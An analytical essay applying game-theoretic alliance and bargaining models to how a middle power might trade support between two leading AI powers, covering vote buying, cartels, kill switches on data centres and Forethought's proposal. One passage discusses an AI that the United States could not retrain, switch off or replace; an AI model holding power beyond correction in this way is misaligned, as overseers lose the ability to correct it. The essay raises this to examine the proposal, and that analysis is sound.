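If the leader and the second power go to war, the middle power can join the second power, which political scientists call balancing, or join the leader, which they call bandwagoning. It can also stay out and deal with whoever wins. The leader is more likely to win, which is a reason to join it, but it would also be the more dangerous neighbour afterwards, which is a reason to join the second power. A state that stays out avoids the first war but may then have to face the victor alone.

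### A stronger ally wins more and takes more

Krainin (2014), in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, models three states that know each other's strength and bargain only once. They always settle without war, but the threat of war determines who allies with whom. A strong ally makes an alliance more threatening to the state outside it, but also demands a larger share of what the alliance gains. A state therefore joins the stronger of the other two (bandwagons) if its own payoff within an alliance rises steadily with its partner's resources, and joins the weaker (balances) if that payoff falls steadily.

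To illustrate the trade-off with the running example, suppose that the prize is everything the three states have, of which the middle power holds 0.20 in peacetime, and that victorious allies divide it in proportion to their strength. The table shows what the middle power can expect from partners of different strengths at m = 2, leaving out the costs of war.

| Partner's strength | Outsider's strength | Alliance's chance of winning | Middle power's share of a victory | Middle power expects |
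|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 35 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 45 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 55 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 65 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The middle power does better with a stronger partner until the partner's strength reaches about 51. Beyond that point victory is already likely, and extra strength mostly lets the partner take a larger share of the gains. In the running example, the middle power chooses between partners with strengths of 35 and 45. Its payoff is still rising in that range, so it would join the leader.

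Many scholars expect states to combine against the strongest. Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) models three ways a state can respond to a threat: put more of its own resources into arms, try to defuse the threat by bargaining, or form an alliance. It finds no general tendency to balance. Wagner (2004) explains the balancing that does occur as a kind of insurance against later changes in military strength.

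The figures in the table depend on the allies keeping to the agreed split after they win. A middle power with 20 could not force a partner with 45 to honor it.

### If the allies fight each other after winning

Polborn and Polborn account for this problem in the model where they replace certain victory with the win-probability formula. In peace, each of three players receives a share of the prize equal to its strength. Any player can attack another, and the third can then join either side or wait. The losers drop out with nothing. If two players remain, they can share the prize in proportion to their strength or fight again for all of it, and neither can make a binding promise not to fight.

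When m is above 1, the stronger survivor always attacks. For example, if the leader and the middle power were the last two, the leader would have 69 percent of the prize in peace but an 84 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. If the middle power joins an alliance, it therefore has to win twice, first alongside its partner and then against it. If it stays out of the first war, it has to fight only the winner. The table gives its prospects once a war between the other two has begun.

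| Middle power's choice | Chance its side wins the first war | Chance it then beats its partner | It expects, if allies fight | It expects, if allies split by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the rival | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Joins the leader | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Stays out | n/a | n/a | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The value of staying out comes from two possibilities. With probability 0.62 the leader wins the first war, and the middle power then has a 16 percent chance against it. With probability 0.38 the second power wins, and the middle power's chance is 25 percent. Together these give 0.20, which is better than either alliance if the allies will fight each other later. (The last column assumes that a state that stays out has no agreement with anyone and still has to fight the winner.)

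Joining the leader is the worst choice in this case. More generally, Polborn and Polborn prove that a bystander never joins the stronger of two fighters when m is above 1. A bystander that joins the stronger side risks elimination in the first war and, if its side wins, will face the stronger opponent next. If it waits, it avoids the first risk and may face the weaker opponent instead, if that one wins. A very weak bystander doesn't join the weaker fighter either.

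Some alliances form even though both partners know they will fight each other later. In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, fear of that second fight stops the weaker partner from joining. When outcomes are uncertain, though, it may accept the gamble if it is nearly as strong as the other partner. Suppose the leader still has 45, but the other two have 29 and 26. The state with 26 would expect 0.27 from a joint attack on the leader, slightly more than the 0.26 it has in peace. With the actual strengths of 35 and 20, the weakest state would expect only 0.15, against 0.20 in peace, so it would refuse to join the second power in an attack.

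In the running example, the leader and the second power are the only pair that would both agree to attack the third state. They would defeat the middle power with probability 0.94 and then fight each other. The second power would expect 0.355 from this, compared with 0.350 in peace. Almost any losses from fighting would wipe out so small a gain, but the example shows that a middle power can't assume its two larger neighbours will always be on opposite sides.

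### How neutrality can tempt the leader

If everyone expects the middle power to stay neutral, the leader has a reason to attack the second power. The leader expects 0.52 from that war, well above the 0.45 it has in peace, while the second power's prospects fall from 0.35 to 0.28. Staying out looks safe for the middle power, which expects 0.196 from a war between the other two, compared with 0.200 in peace.

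The middle power could remove the leader's reason for war by promising to help the second power against any attack. The leader would then expect only 0.40 from war and would prefer peace. But the promise isn't credible, because once war began the middle power would do better by waiting. It also has little incentive to find a way to bind itself, since it would gain less than 0.01 from preventing the war.

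The leader has to attack the second power first. If it attacked the third power instead, the second would expect a payoff of 0.45 from helping the third and 0.44 from waiting, so it would help. That margin is small, and the second power may prefer to wait when it is close in strength to the leader and both are much stronger than the third. Polborn and Polborn see this pattern in Rome's Second Triumvirate, in which Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared power. Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest, in 36 BC while Antony stood aside, and later defeated Antony.

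All of these results leave out the losses from fighting. If each state that fights loses 0.05 of the prize in each war, as in the earlier sections, the leader no longer expects to gain by attacking the second power and then the middle power. Doing so would be worth 0.44 to it, slightly less than peace. The middle power would also have more reason to prevent a war, because staying out would be worth 0.15 to it instead of 0.20.

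More destructive wars do not always make the weakest state safer. Polborn and Polborn give an example with strengths of 50, 40 and 10 and m = 2.2. If war destroys nothing, all three states remain at peace. They then assume that a war destroys more of the prize when the two sides are evenly matched, since such a war would probably be long. This gives the two strongest states good reason not to fight each other, so the second can safely let the leader eliminate the weakest. Under these assumptions, the leader expects 0.52 from the attack, up from 0.50, the second state expects 0.44, up from 0.40, and the weakest expects almost nothing.

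A middle power without nuclear weapons could be in a similar position if the two leading AI powers both have them. The danger of nuclear war would protect the two leaders from each other, so either could let the other dominate a smaller state at less risk to itself.

### When the second power forces a choice

A middle power that prefers peace may still join a war that another power starts. The next table shows how its prospects in the running example change as wars become more decisive. Its prospects in peace are 0.20 in every row.

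| Decisiveness (m) | Joins the rival | Joins the leader | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Joining the rival becomes better than staying out at around m = 3.2. Above that, the leader would probably win the first war, and the middle power would have almost no chance against it alone. Helping the second power is also less risky than before, because the two together are stronger than the leader.

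The second power can take advantage of this. Suppose it proposes a joint attack on the leader at m = 4. The middle power refuses, because it expects 0.07 from the attack and 0.20 from peace. But if the second power attacks anyway, peace is no longer available, and the middle power joins because 0.07 is better than the 0.05 it would get by waiting. The second power expects 0.62 from this sequence, compared with 0.35 in peace, so it gains by attacking first. Polborn and Polborn prove that this always happens if m is high enough, the leader has less than half of the total strength and no two players are equally strong.

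They also offer it as one interpretation of how the First World War began. Austria and Serbia may have preferred a war that would draw in Germany and Russia, which were less keen to start one but would fight once it began. In this reading, the smaller states forced the larger ones into war, so the model can apply even when the attacker is not a great power.

When wars are moderately decisive (moderate values of m), the middle power prefers to wait, which protects an AI leader from a coalition. If AI made wars much more decisive, the leader would lose that protection. The second power could attack before it had an ally, and the middle power would then join it. The leader might respond by striking first, but at high values of m the middle power would still join the second power.

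Polborn and Polborn wrote their model for juntas and other small ruling groups, and say it is not meant to directly answer questions about war between states. Members of a junta who lose a power struggle may be killed or expelled, whereas defeated states usually survive in some form, so a middle power has less to fear from its partner than in the model. The model also excludes side payments, but a real leader could offer trade, technology or protection to keep the middle power out of a hostile alliance, and the middle power could ask for these in advance.

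### If allies can keep their promises

If allies can bind themselves to share the prize according to their strength, the middle power expects 0.24 from joining the leader, 0.22 from joining the rival and 0.20 from staying out (last column of the earlier table). Joining the leader is then its best choice, whereas without a binding agreement it is the worst. The middle power always has a better chance of victory with the leader than with the rival, but that chance is worth little if it expects the leader to attack it afterwards.

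The middle power therefore has more reason to join the leader when promises are enforceable, and more reason to stay out when it distrusts both sides. This assumes that it trusts them equally, which may be wrong. If it trusts the rival to share but expects the leader to betray it, it stands to get 0.22 from the rival and 0.13 from the leader, so it joins the rival. In the earlier two-sided calculation with war costs, that would cut what the leader can demand from 0.67 to 0.50. A leader that cannot win the middle power's trust still benefits if the middle power distrusts the rival too.

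The ranking also depends on the terms of the split. The second power could match the leader's offer by promising the middle power 40 percent of a joint victory instead of the 36 percent that its strength implies. The two offers are close enough that a small difference in how reliable they seem could outweigh the leader's better odds.

A leader might instead try to keep the middle power neutral by promising not to attack it after defeating the second power. If the leader also shared the prize in proportion to strength, the middle power would expect 0.28, more than from fighting on either side. The leader would not make that offer, because it would have to fight the second power alone and would expect only 0.43, less than it has in peace. It would have to offer the middle power a smaller share.

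Such promises matter most once the second power is gone, but that is also when they are hardest to make binding, because the middle power can no longer punish a broken promise by changing sides. An alliance treaty might then protect it no better than the public pledges that Patell and Guest discuss. A middle power would be safer if, after the war, the leader still needed something that the middle power could withhold.

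### Allying with an enemy

In Polborn and Polborn's model, each player's strength is fixed, so a state that distrusts its partner can protect itself only by refusing the alliance. Niou and Zeigler also allow states to respond by arming, and conclude that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies. They also find that some rivalry between allies can make both better off, so a state may rationally choose a risky partnership with an enemy over a more secure one with a friend.

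Their model, in which allies may end up fighting each other, is another way to test the middle power's choice. The table shows what the middle power expects to get in the running example, as a share of all the resources the three states start with. The figures are far below 0.20 because the states put so much of their resources into arms.

| Middle power's partner | Complete trust | Even chance of collapse |
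|---|---|---|
| Second power | 0.091 | 0.097 |
| Leader | 0.087 | 0.084 |

Distrust makes an alliance with the second power slightly more valuable to the middle power. Both allies arm more heavily, which improves their odds against the leader and gives the middle power a fair chance if the alliance breaks up. If the middle power allies with the leader instead, distrust raises the share of its resources that it must put into arms from 6 percent to 67 percent. But the enemy is then the second power, which has less to take, and the middle power puts more resources into the extra arms than it gains from them.

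The running example therefore supports the advice to balance with enemies but not the advice to bandwagon with friends, because even with complete trust, the middle power does slightly better by joining the second power. The difference is small, and Niou and Zeigler present their rule as a general tendency, so the example is a reason to treat the rule cautiously but not to reject it.

It also differs from the earlier result that trust leads the middle power to join the leader, because that result assumed an alliance fights with its full strength. When trusting allies free-ride instead, the leader is a less useful ally than its resources suggest. Whether trust favours the leader therefore depends partly on whether allies commit their strength to the fight.

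In the model, a state cannot stay out in the sense used here, because without an alliance all three states fight each other. The middle power's expected payoff from that fight is 0.11, more than it would get by allying with either of the others, even with some rivalry to discourage free-riding. So the result that rivalry can improve an alliance does not show that a middle power should join one.

The historical cases that Niou and Zeigler describe suggest why states do so anyway. In 1833 the Ottoman Empire signed an alliance with Russia, which it had already fought ten times, because it urgently needed help against an Egyptian advance. It was already under attack, so it could not stay out. In exchange, Russia gained a say over the passage of foreign warships through the Dardanelles. The two states fought three more wars over the next 81 years.

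After Iran's revolution of 1978–79, Saudi Arabia and its smaller Gulf neighbours faced two dangerous states. Iran threatened to export its revolution, and Iraq had long claimed some of their territory. They sided with Iraq, paid for much of its war against Iran and let it use their territory. They also protected themselves against Iraq by forming the Gulf Cooperation Council and moving closer to the United States. Iraq invaded Kuwait, one of the council's members, in 1990.

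The Gulf states helped the enemy they feared less while building other ties in case it turned on them. A middle power today could likewise give the second AI power limited help against the leader while keeping its own defences and other partners. But the more help it held back, the less it would reduce the leader's leverage.

### Why alignments are hard to predict

In the models above, the third power usually chooses once, knowing everyone's strength. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017) studies a third party that can enter an ongoing conflict. In a war of attrition, both sides suffer losses for as long as they fight, until one gives up, and neither knows how long the other is willing to continue. The third party cares who wins, and if it takes sides, it also wants to be on the winning side.

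A middle power's wish to help the side it prefers can conflict with its wish to be on the winning side. It might prefer the second power to win but think the leader more likely to. It would then have to weigh the value of helping the second power against the harm it would suffer if that power lost. Its judgement could change as the war went on and it learned more about how long each side could last.

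Powell identifies a "boomerang" effect that tends to make the third party's choice unpredictable and coalitions unstable over time. As an illustration, if everyone expected the middle power to help the leader in a war against a second power, a second power with little resolve would give up early. One that kept fighting would probably be unusually determined, which would make it a more attractive partner than it had seemed at the start. A small change in what states know could therefore reverse an alignment that looked settled.

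The same problem makes a third party's contribution hard to measure. States choose which conflicts to enter and when, so a state that often joins the side about to win will appear to have caused victories that would have happened anyway. Powell warns that this selection can distort estimates of the effects of intervention. An AI leader's record of successful allies would therefore be weak evidence that those allies had made it stronger.

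Waiting can also be profitable. In Powell's model, the third party receives a continuing gain or loss while the fighting lasts. A middle power that sold chips or data-centre capacity to both AI powers might earn more as their rivalry intensified, so it would have a reason to delay choosing a side and keep both of them bidding. A middle power whose trade depended on peace between the two would lose more with each month of rivalry.

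## What can a middle power charge for its support?

A middle power that both AI powers want as an ally can sell its support to the higher bidder. In the running example, the leader can demand 0.83 of the prize with the middle power's help, 0.67 if the middle power stays out, and 0.50 if it joins the rival. The leader would therefore pay up to 0.15 for the help of a middle power that would otherwise stay out, and up to 0.32 if it would otherwise join the rival. (The prices come from unrounded figures.)

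The second power would also pay up to 0.32 for the middle power's support, because it keeps only 0.17 if the middle power joins the leader, whereas the two of them together would keep 0.50. If the leader and the second power bid openly against each other, the price should rise to 0.32. Whichever of them wins, the leader ends up with 0.50, the second power with 0.17 and the middle power with 0.32. The middle power is the weakest state, but it gets almost twice as much as the second power.

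If the middle power asks for that much, the leader gives up its whole gain to win its support. The coalition can extract 0.83 from the second power, but nearly two-fifths of that goes to the middle power. The leader would have been better off if the middle power had stayed out and asked for nothing.

### Will the leader believe the threat?

The leader pays the higher price only if it believes the middle power would otherwise join the rival. Suppose the leader thinks that, without a deal, the middle power would join the rival with probability q and stay out with probability 1 − q. The most the leader would pay is then 0.15 + 0.17q, which is about 0.24 if it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

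The leader has some reason to doubt the middle power's threat to join the rival. In the earlier model, where allies fight each other after winning, the middle power expected 0.15 from joining the rival and 0.20 from staying out, so a leader that knew this could treat the threat as a bluff. The threat becomes believable if the rival has offered enough to make up the difference. The middle power therefore needs a real offer from the rival, even if it never means to accept.

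The leader can also punish a state for switching. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that the United States might retaliate against allies that tried to build their own frontier AI. It could impose tariffs on unrelated goods or withhold intelligence, and Leicht saw no clever AI policy that would prevent this. An ally that threatened to supply China could expect a response at least as harsh.

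Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers to build enough capacity of their own to keep a real choice between the United States and China, without cutting valuable ties to either. That capacity could be worth building even if it were never the best available, because it would raise q.

Middle powers' options also depend on the two large powers. Leicht argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that if both restrict their best models to trusted partners, middle powers will have to pick a patron. If both instead compete to sell AI as countries sell oil, middle powers can deal with each of them, as Kazakhstan has by joining both AI blocs. A middle power should get more in return for an exclusive commitment, since the commitment also denies help to the rival, but it can make one only once.

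### No split is safe from a better offer

The bidding so far involved one seller and two buyers. But the leader and the second power could also make a deal with each other and leave the middle power with nothing. Cooperative game theory studies bargaining in which any group can form and make a binding agreement about how to share what it wins.

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines the core as the set of payoffs that no coalition can improve upon. Suppose that the stronger side always wins, war costs nothing, and a coalition with more than half of the total strength takes the whole prize. If the leader has a strength of 45, the second power 35 and the middle power 20, any two of them can win. If the leader offers the middle power 0.32 of the prize, the second power would get nothing, so it can offer the middle power 0.50 instead. That would leave the leader with nothing, so it can offer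 the second power 0.60 to change sides. Someone can always make a better offer, so the core is empty. Serrano reads an empty core as a sign that any agreement would be fragile.

*The Core*, course material on game theory by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, includes a theorem that shows when this stops. In a win-or-lose contest, the core is empty unless some player has a veto, meaning that the others cannot win without that player. If any players have a veto, those without one get nothing. A leader with 55 has a veto and needs no ally.

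A leader with exactly 50 also has a veto, but it needs one of the two followers to win. Either will do, so the followers can stop the leader only if both refuse. Each would rather sell its support for a small sum than see the other sell. The price of support may therefore collapse before the leader is strong enough to win alone.

### What each state is worth on average

The Shapley value always gives a measure of what a state's support is worth, even when the core is empty and gives none. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a win-or-lose contest where states join a coalition one at a time, a state's value is the share of all possible joining orders in which its arrival takes the coalition past half.

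| Strengths | Leader's value | Value of each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 45, 25, 15, 15 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 45, 35, 10, 10 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 55, 30, 15 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the second state to arrive always gets the credit, and each state is second in a third of the orders. So the middle power is worth as much as the leader, although it has less than half the leader's strength.

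With strengths of 45, 25, 15 and 15, the leader gets the credit for completing a majority if it arrives second or third. If it arrives first, it has no partner yet, and if it arrives last, the other three already have 55. Its value is therefore 1/2. The state with 25 is worth no more than a state with 15, because either can give the leader a majority, and the other three can win without the leader only if they all join together.

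Serrano presents the Shapley value mainly as a fair way to reward contributions, so it may not predict what states would give for support. It assigns the middle power 1/3, close to the 0.32 from the bidding, but its shares for the other two powers differ from the bidding's 0.50 for the leader and 0.17 for the second power.

### Why several small sellers are cheaper than one large one

The third row of the table divides the middle power of the running example into two states with 10 each. The leader now needs only one of them, while the second power needs both. Together the two states are still worth 1/3, but the leader's value rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the second power's falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The leader can also make the two states compete to sell it their support, because it can do without either one.

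*Noncooperative Bargaining in Apex Games and the Kernel* (Montero, 1999) analyses contests in which one large player needs only one small partner to win, and the small players can win without it only if they all unite. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of the prize, and bargaining continues until everyone in a proposed coalition accepts. With four players, the large one can expect 2/5 of the prize and each small one 1/5. The small players get more than their Shapley value, partly because they sometimes unite.

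These are averages taken before anyone knows which coalition will form. A small state that becomes the leader's partner gets more, and the others get nothing. Montero reports that theories disagree about how much more. Some predict an even split between the two partners, however many small states there are. Others predict that the small partner gets only what it could expect from an alliance of all the small states, which is a third of the prize if there are three of them and a ninth if there are nine.

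A leader might pay even less by making its offers depend on what others do. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently. The same method could work on the three followers with 25, 15 and 15. Suppose that if they hold together, they beat the leader and each take a third of the prize. The leader promises 0.34 of the prize to a follower that joins it alone, but only 0.01 to each if more than one joins.

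Each follower does better by joining, whatever it expects the others to do. If the others hold out, 0.34 is more than the third it would get by holding out too. If another follower joins, resistance will fail anyway, and 0.01 is better than nothing. So all three join, and the leader gives up 0.03 to get the whole prize. This requires the followers to believe the promise of 0.34, although the leader never has to keep it.

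*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* explains that a buyer who bribes more people than necessary makes each of them less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe. It gives the real example of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who seems to have tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. An AI leader could do something similar by publicizing every new partner.

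Early sellers may do better than late ones. *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) models a buyer that approaches several sellers. Each seller's alternative to a deal is better when more of the others remain unsigned. If the buyer can approach each seller only once, it first makes good offers to several at once, then signs the rest one by one with offers close in value to the worst alternative any of them could face. If it can return repeatedly, the sellers can sometimes delay it, but they eventually give in. These results hold even though Genicot and Ray assume that the sellers never fail to coordinate.

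The United Arab Emirates may be an example of a middle power that offered its support early and got good terms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) reports that the country was the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre initiative, and used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to win privileged access to American AI. The paper calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Few other countries have as much spare money and energy, though, so its good terms may have had little to do with timing.

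### Could the sellers form a cartel?

If the three followers bargain as a single bloc of 55, they can take the whole prize. But if only two of them merge, this mostly helps the third. Suppose the two states with 15 merge, giving strengths of 45, 30 and 25. Any two can now win, so each is worth 1/3 of the prize. The merged states are worth no more together than they were separately, but the state with 25 has doubled its value without doing anything. Each follower would therefore like the other two to merge.

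Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, find a similar temptation even when everyone can sign binding agreements. In their example, several regions can cut pollution, which benefits all of them equally. When there are four regions and all sign one agreement, each gets a payoff of 8. If one commits to staying out, the other three still do best by cooperating and get 5.5 each, while the outsider gets 9.5, so the full agreement fails. With five regions it succeeds, because if one stayed out, the other four would split up and the outsider would get 10.5 instead of 12.5.

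A cartel of middle powers should therefore be most stable when every member knows that the cartel would collapse if they left. This is true of the followers with 25, 15 and 15, who outweigh the leader only if all three join. But the leader then has to bribe only one of them to break the cartel, so the cartel has to prevent secret deals as well as free-riding.

### Payment after victory

A middle power that sells its support also has to collect the payment. Henke (2019), in *Buying Allies*, finds that many states between the Korean War and the Gulf War were paid to join military coalitions. The payments were subsidies for sending troops or concessions on unrelated issues, and they came mostly from the states that cared most about the operation. According to a review on the scholarly forum ISSF, the United States bargained most of its allies into the Vietnam War, and the Philippines received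 $48 million. Buyers in such cases could expect to need allies again, which gave them a reason to pay.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage could neutralise any adversary with little or no loss to itself, so it might not need allies again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says such an advantage could turn relations among states from anarchy, in which no state rules the others, into a hierarchy. A middle power would then have no way to make the leader deliver what it had promised in return for support.

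*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's decision to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower is first to develop overwhelming AI, keeps control of it, avoids war with its rivals and then respects its ally's sovereignty. Even if each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24 percent. A promise of 0.32 after victory would then be worth about 0.08, less than a guaranteed 0.10 today.

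This arithmetic makes the case against alliance look stronger than it is. A neutral state would also suffer if a superpower lost control of its AI, and might suffer badly in a war between superpowers. Because neutrality does not remove those two dangers, they are better arguments for trying to stop the race than for staying neutral. Some of the same researchers propose stopping it through an agreement against superintelligence. The last condition matters most directly to what a middle power should ask for in return for its support, because it concerns whether the ally will deliver what it promised.

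The natural solution is for the middle power to collect its reward before it gives its support. Technology is the simplest reward to collect early, since the leader can't easily take back chips or factories on the middle power's territory. The leader could also share a copy of an AI model, but the copy would soon be out of date. Access to the newest models would be worth more, but the leader could withdraw it at any time.

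A third thing a middle power can ask for in return is shared control over the leader's AI infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI scenario *AI 2027*, suggests something similar for a deal between the superpowers. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. The United States could also build its new centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal broke down.

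If the leader gives the reward in advance, it faces the opposite problem, because the middle power may then do less than it promised. The two could trade in instalments, such as a year of chips for a year of model access, so that neither ever owes much. This works while both expect to keep trading. If both know the year in which the leader will stop needing chips, the leader has no reason to honour the last exchange, and the middle power has less reason to deliver in the one before.

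### Forethought's proposal

In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan for trading support in this way. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* addresses liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence, perhaps leaving the United States with 99 percent of world output. But it describes the outcome as uncertain enough that the United States still needs these countries' help to beat China.

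Under the plan, middle powers would help the United States in return for lasting access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for allied armed forces. If the United States refuses, they should be willing to turn to China, and ultimately sell it the chips and chip-making equipment they now supply to America. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

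Several of its other suggestions would give the United States more to lose by cutting off its allies. Middle powers could host American companies' data centres, invest heavily in those companies and become large customers. They could also build the factories, robots and batteries that AI needs to produce physical goods. Much later, they could demand kill switches on data centres in the United States, which would let them destroy the data centres if the United States withdrew access.

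Forethought hopes that access alone might be enough. AI creates economic value only when combined with things like factories, skilled workers and supplier relationships, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price and capture only a small part of the value, much of the gain should go to other countries. This would make the payment partly self-enforcing. One difficulty, raised in Reed's interview with Leicht, is that the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its partners out.

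If access fails to preserve their power, middle powers should demand that American superintelligence refuse to help crush them, which at a minimum means refusing to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, the United States gives up little by agreeing, because it can still become as rich as it likes and has no important interest in ruling its allies. But Reed points out that a dominant power might want an ally's land, a military base or a resource. It would then give up something valuable by accepting the limit.

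### Does the proposal answer the Vassal's Wager?

The proposal is meant to win concessions from the United States while it still needs help. The table shows why timing matters. In it, the leader grows while the second power stays at 35 and the middle power at 20, with m = 2 and the usual costs.

| Leader's strength | Most it would pay if the middle power would otherwise stay out | Most it would pay if the middle power would otherwise join the rival |
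|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

If the leader doubles its strength, the most the middle power can demand for its support falls by more than half, even though the middle power is as strong as before. Forethought likewise warns that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait.

Middle powers' leverage from supply chains may also run out sooner than they expect. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding supplies, but predicts that superpowers would build domestic replacements within a few years. A threat to supply China instead might speed up that effort. A middle power that carried out the threat would still be relying on a superpower to reward its support, and would have no better assurance from China.

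Kill switches come closest to answering the objection, because they could still deter the leader after it stopped needing chips. But they would have to keep working even if the leader directed a superintelligence to disable them. The middle power would also have to be willing to use them, even though destroying data centres on American soil would invite retaliation from a much stronger state. The threat would be somewhat more credible if the data centres were in a third country, as in Kokotajlo's plan.

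An AI that refuses to attack allies would solve the commitment problem more directly, because the promise would no longer depend on what American leaders wanted later. But Forethought recognises that the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. It would in effect have to hand the AI political and military power permanently. Its allies would then have to verify that no group of people or other AI systems could take that power back, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Few governments would give up that much for chips, especially if they thought they could soon make their own.

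Forethought therefore suggests a shorter commitment, under which the AI would refuse to help crush a middle power for the next two years. This would cover a period in which AI might improve very quickly through better software alone, so withholding new chips would do little to slow the leader. After that, further growth would require more hardware, and suppliers would regain their leverage. But if the leader used those two years to build its own supply chain, its allies would have nothing left to withhold when the commitment expired.

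## Does a third power make a peaceful settlement harder to reach?

So far, the states have bargained over a prize they can divide. An AI agreement might instead set one rule for everyone, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any model. Gallop studies three states that bargain over a shared policy and finds that sometimes no policy exists that all three prefer to war.

This is odd because the model excludes both causes of war that Fearon finds convincing. Every state knows the others' strengths, costs and aims, and every agreement is binding. Poor negotiating is not to blame either, because the proposal comes from outside, as if from a neutral mediator who cares only about peace and will find an acceptable policy if there is one.

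### Three possible wars instead of one

In Gallop's model, each state has an ideal policy, which is a point on a line, and loses more the further the final policy is from that point. Each state either accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others. If only two states are fighting, the third decides whether to join. Fighting also causes losses, the odds of winning follow the ratio formula with m = 1, and the winner imposes its ideal policy on all three.

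Suppose the three powers in the running example are negotiating a limit on AI development, where 0 is the strictest limit and 1 is no limit. The middle power wants 0, the second power wants 0.3 and the leader wants 1. War would reduce each power's payoff by 0.1.

If the leader and the middle power were the only states, the leader would win a war between them with probability 45/65, so the limit after a war would average 0.69. The middle power would accept any limit up to 0.79, and the leader any limit down to 0.59. These ranges must overlap because both states compare the offer with the same war.

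With the second power present, the middle power could fight that power instead. If it lost, the limit would be 0.3, which is much better for it than 1. The average limit after that war would be 0.19, so the middle power now accepts nothing above 0.29. The leader still accepts nothing below 0.59, so no limit satisfies both.

Each of the three states has two possible opponents, so a settlement has to pass six tests instead of two.

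| State | Possible opponent | Average limit after that war | Limits it prefers to that war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power | Second power | 0.19 | Up to 0.29 |
| Middle power | Leader | 0.69 | Up to 0.79 |
| Second power | Middle power | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Second power | Leader | 0.69 | Up to 0.79 |
| Leader | Middle power | 0.69 | 0.59 and above |
| Leader | Second power | 0.69 | 0.59 and above |

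The more damage war does, the less each state demands. If war did 0.3 of damage to each state, the middle power would accept a limit as high as 0.49 and the leader would accept one as low as 0.39, so any limit between those two would keep the peace. The ranges start to overlap when the damage reaches about 0.25.

### Who else would fight

These figures assume that the third state stays out, but the leader would have reason to join if the other two fought over how strict the limit should be. Joining would reduce the average distance between the limit and the leader's ideal from 0.81 to 0.45, and its losses from the war would be only 0.1.

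An attack by the middle power would therefore start a war among all three, after which the limit would average 0.56. When war costs 0.1, each state would join a war between the other two, so all three again compare the offer with the same war, and they all accept any limit within about 0.1 of 0.56. The likelihood that others would join a war restores the range of acceptable settlements that the second power's presence had removed.

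This protection fails if a state finds war too costly to join. Gallop identifies four possible outcomes, and the running example can produce all of them if we change the costs of war and keep the states' strengths and aims the same.

| Cost of war to middle power, second power, leader | Limits all accept if nobody would join | Limits all accept given who would join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.86 | Agreement |
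| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | None | 0.46 to 0.66 | Peace through deterrence |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.40 | None | None | War between two states |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 | None | None | War among all three |

In the third row, the leader would lose so much from war that it would not join one between the other two. The middle power knows this and attacks the second power. In the bottom row, the leader would join such a war, so the middle power will accept a limit as loose as 0.61. But the second power would not join a war between the leader and the middle power, so the leader will accept nothing tighter than 0.64. When the leader attacks, the middle power does better by attacking the second power to draw it into the war.

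Gallop sees peace through deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China tolerates moderate policies because it expects that the United States would intervene in an invasion. Gallop's example of a general war is Lebanon in 1982, where Israel wanted a friendly government and Syria wanted a client state. Syria could neither deter the Israeli invasion nor let it go unanswered.

A third power can also discourage war without taking a side. *Great Power Intervention and War* (Wolford 2022) models a great power that may intervene in a war between other states and demand concessions from the winner. The possibility of intervention makes victory less valuable, so a declining state has less reason to attack before it weakens further.

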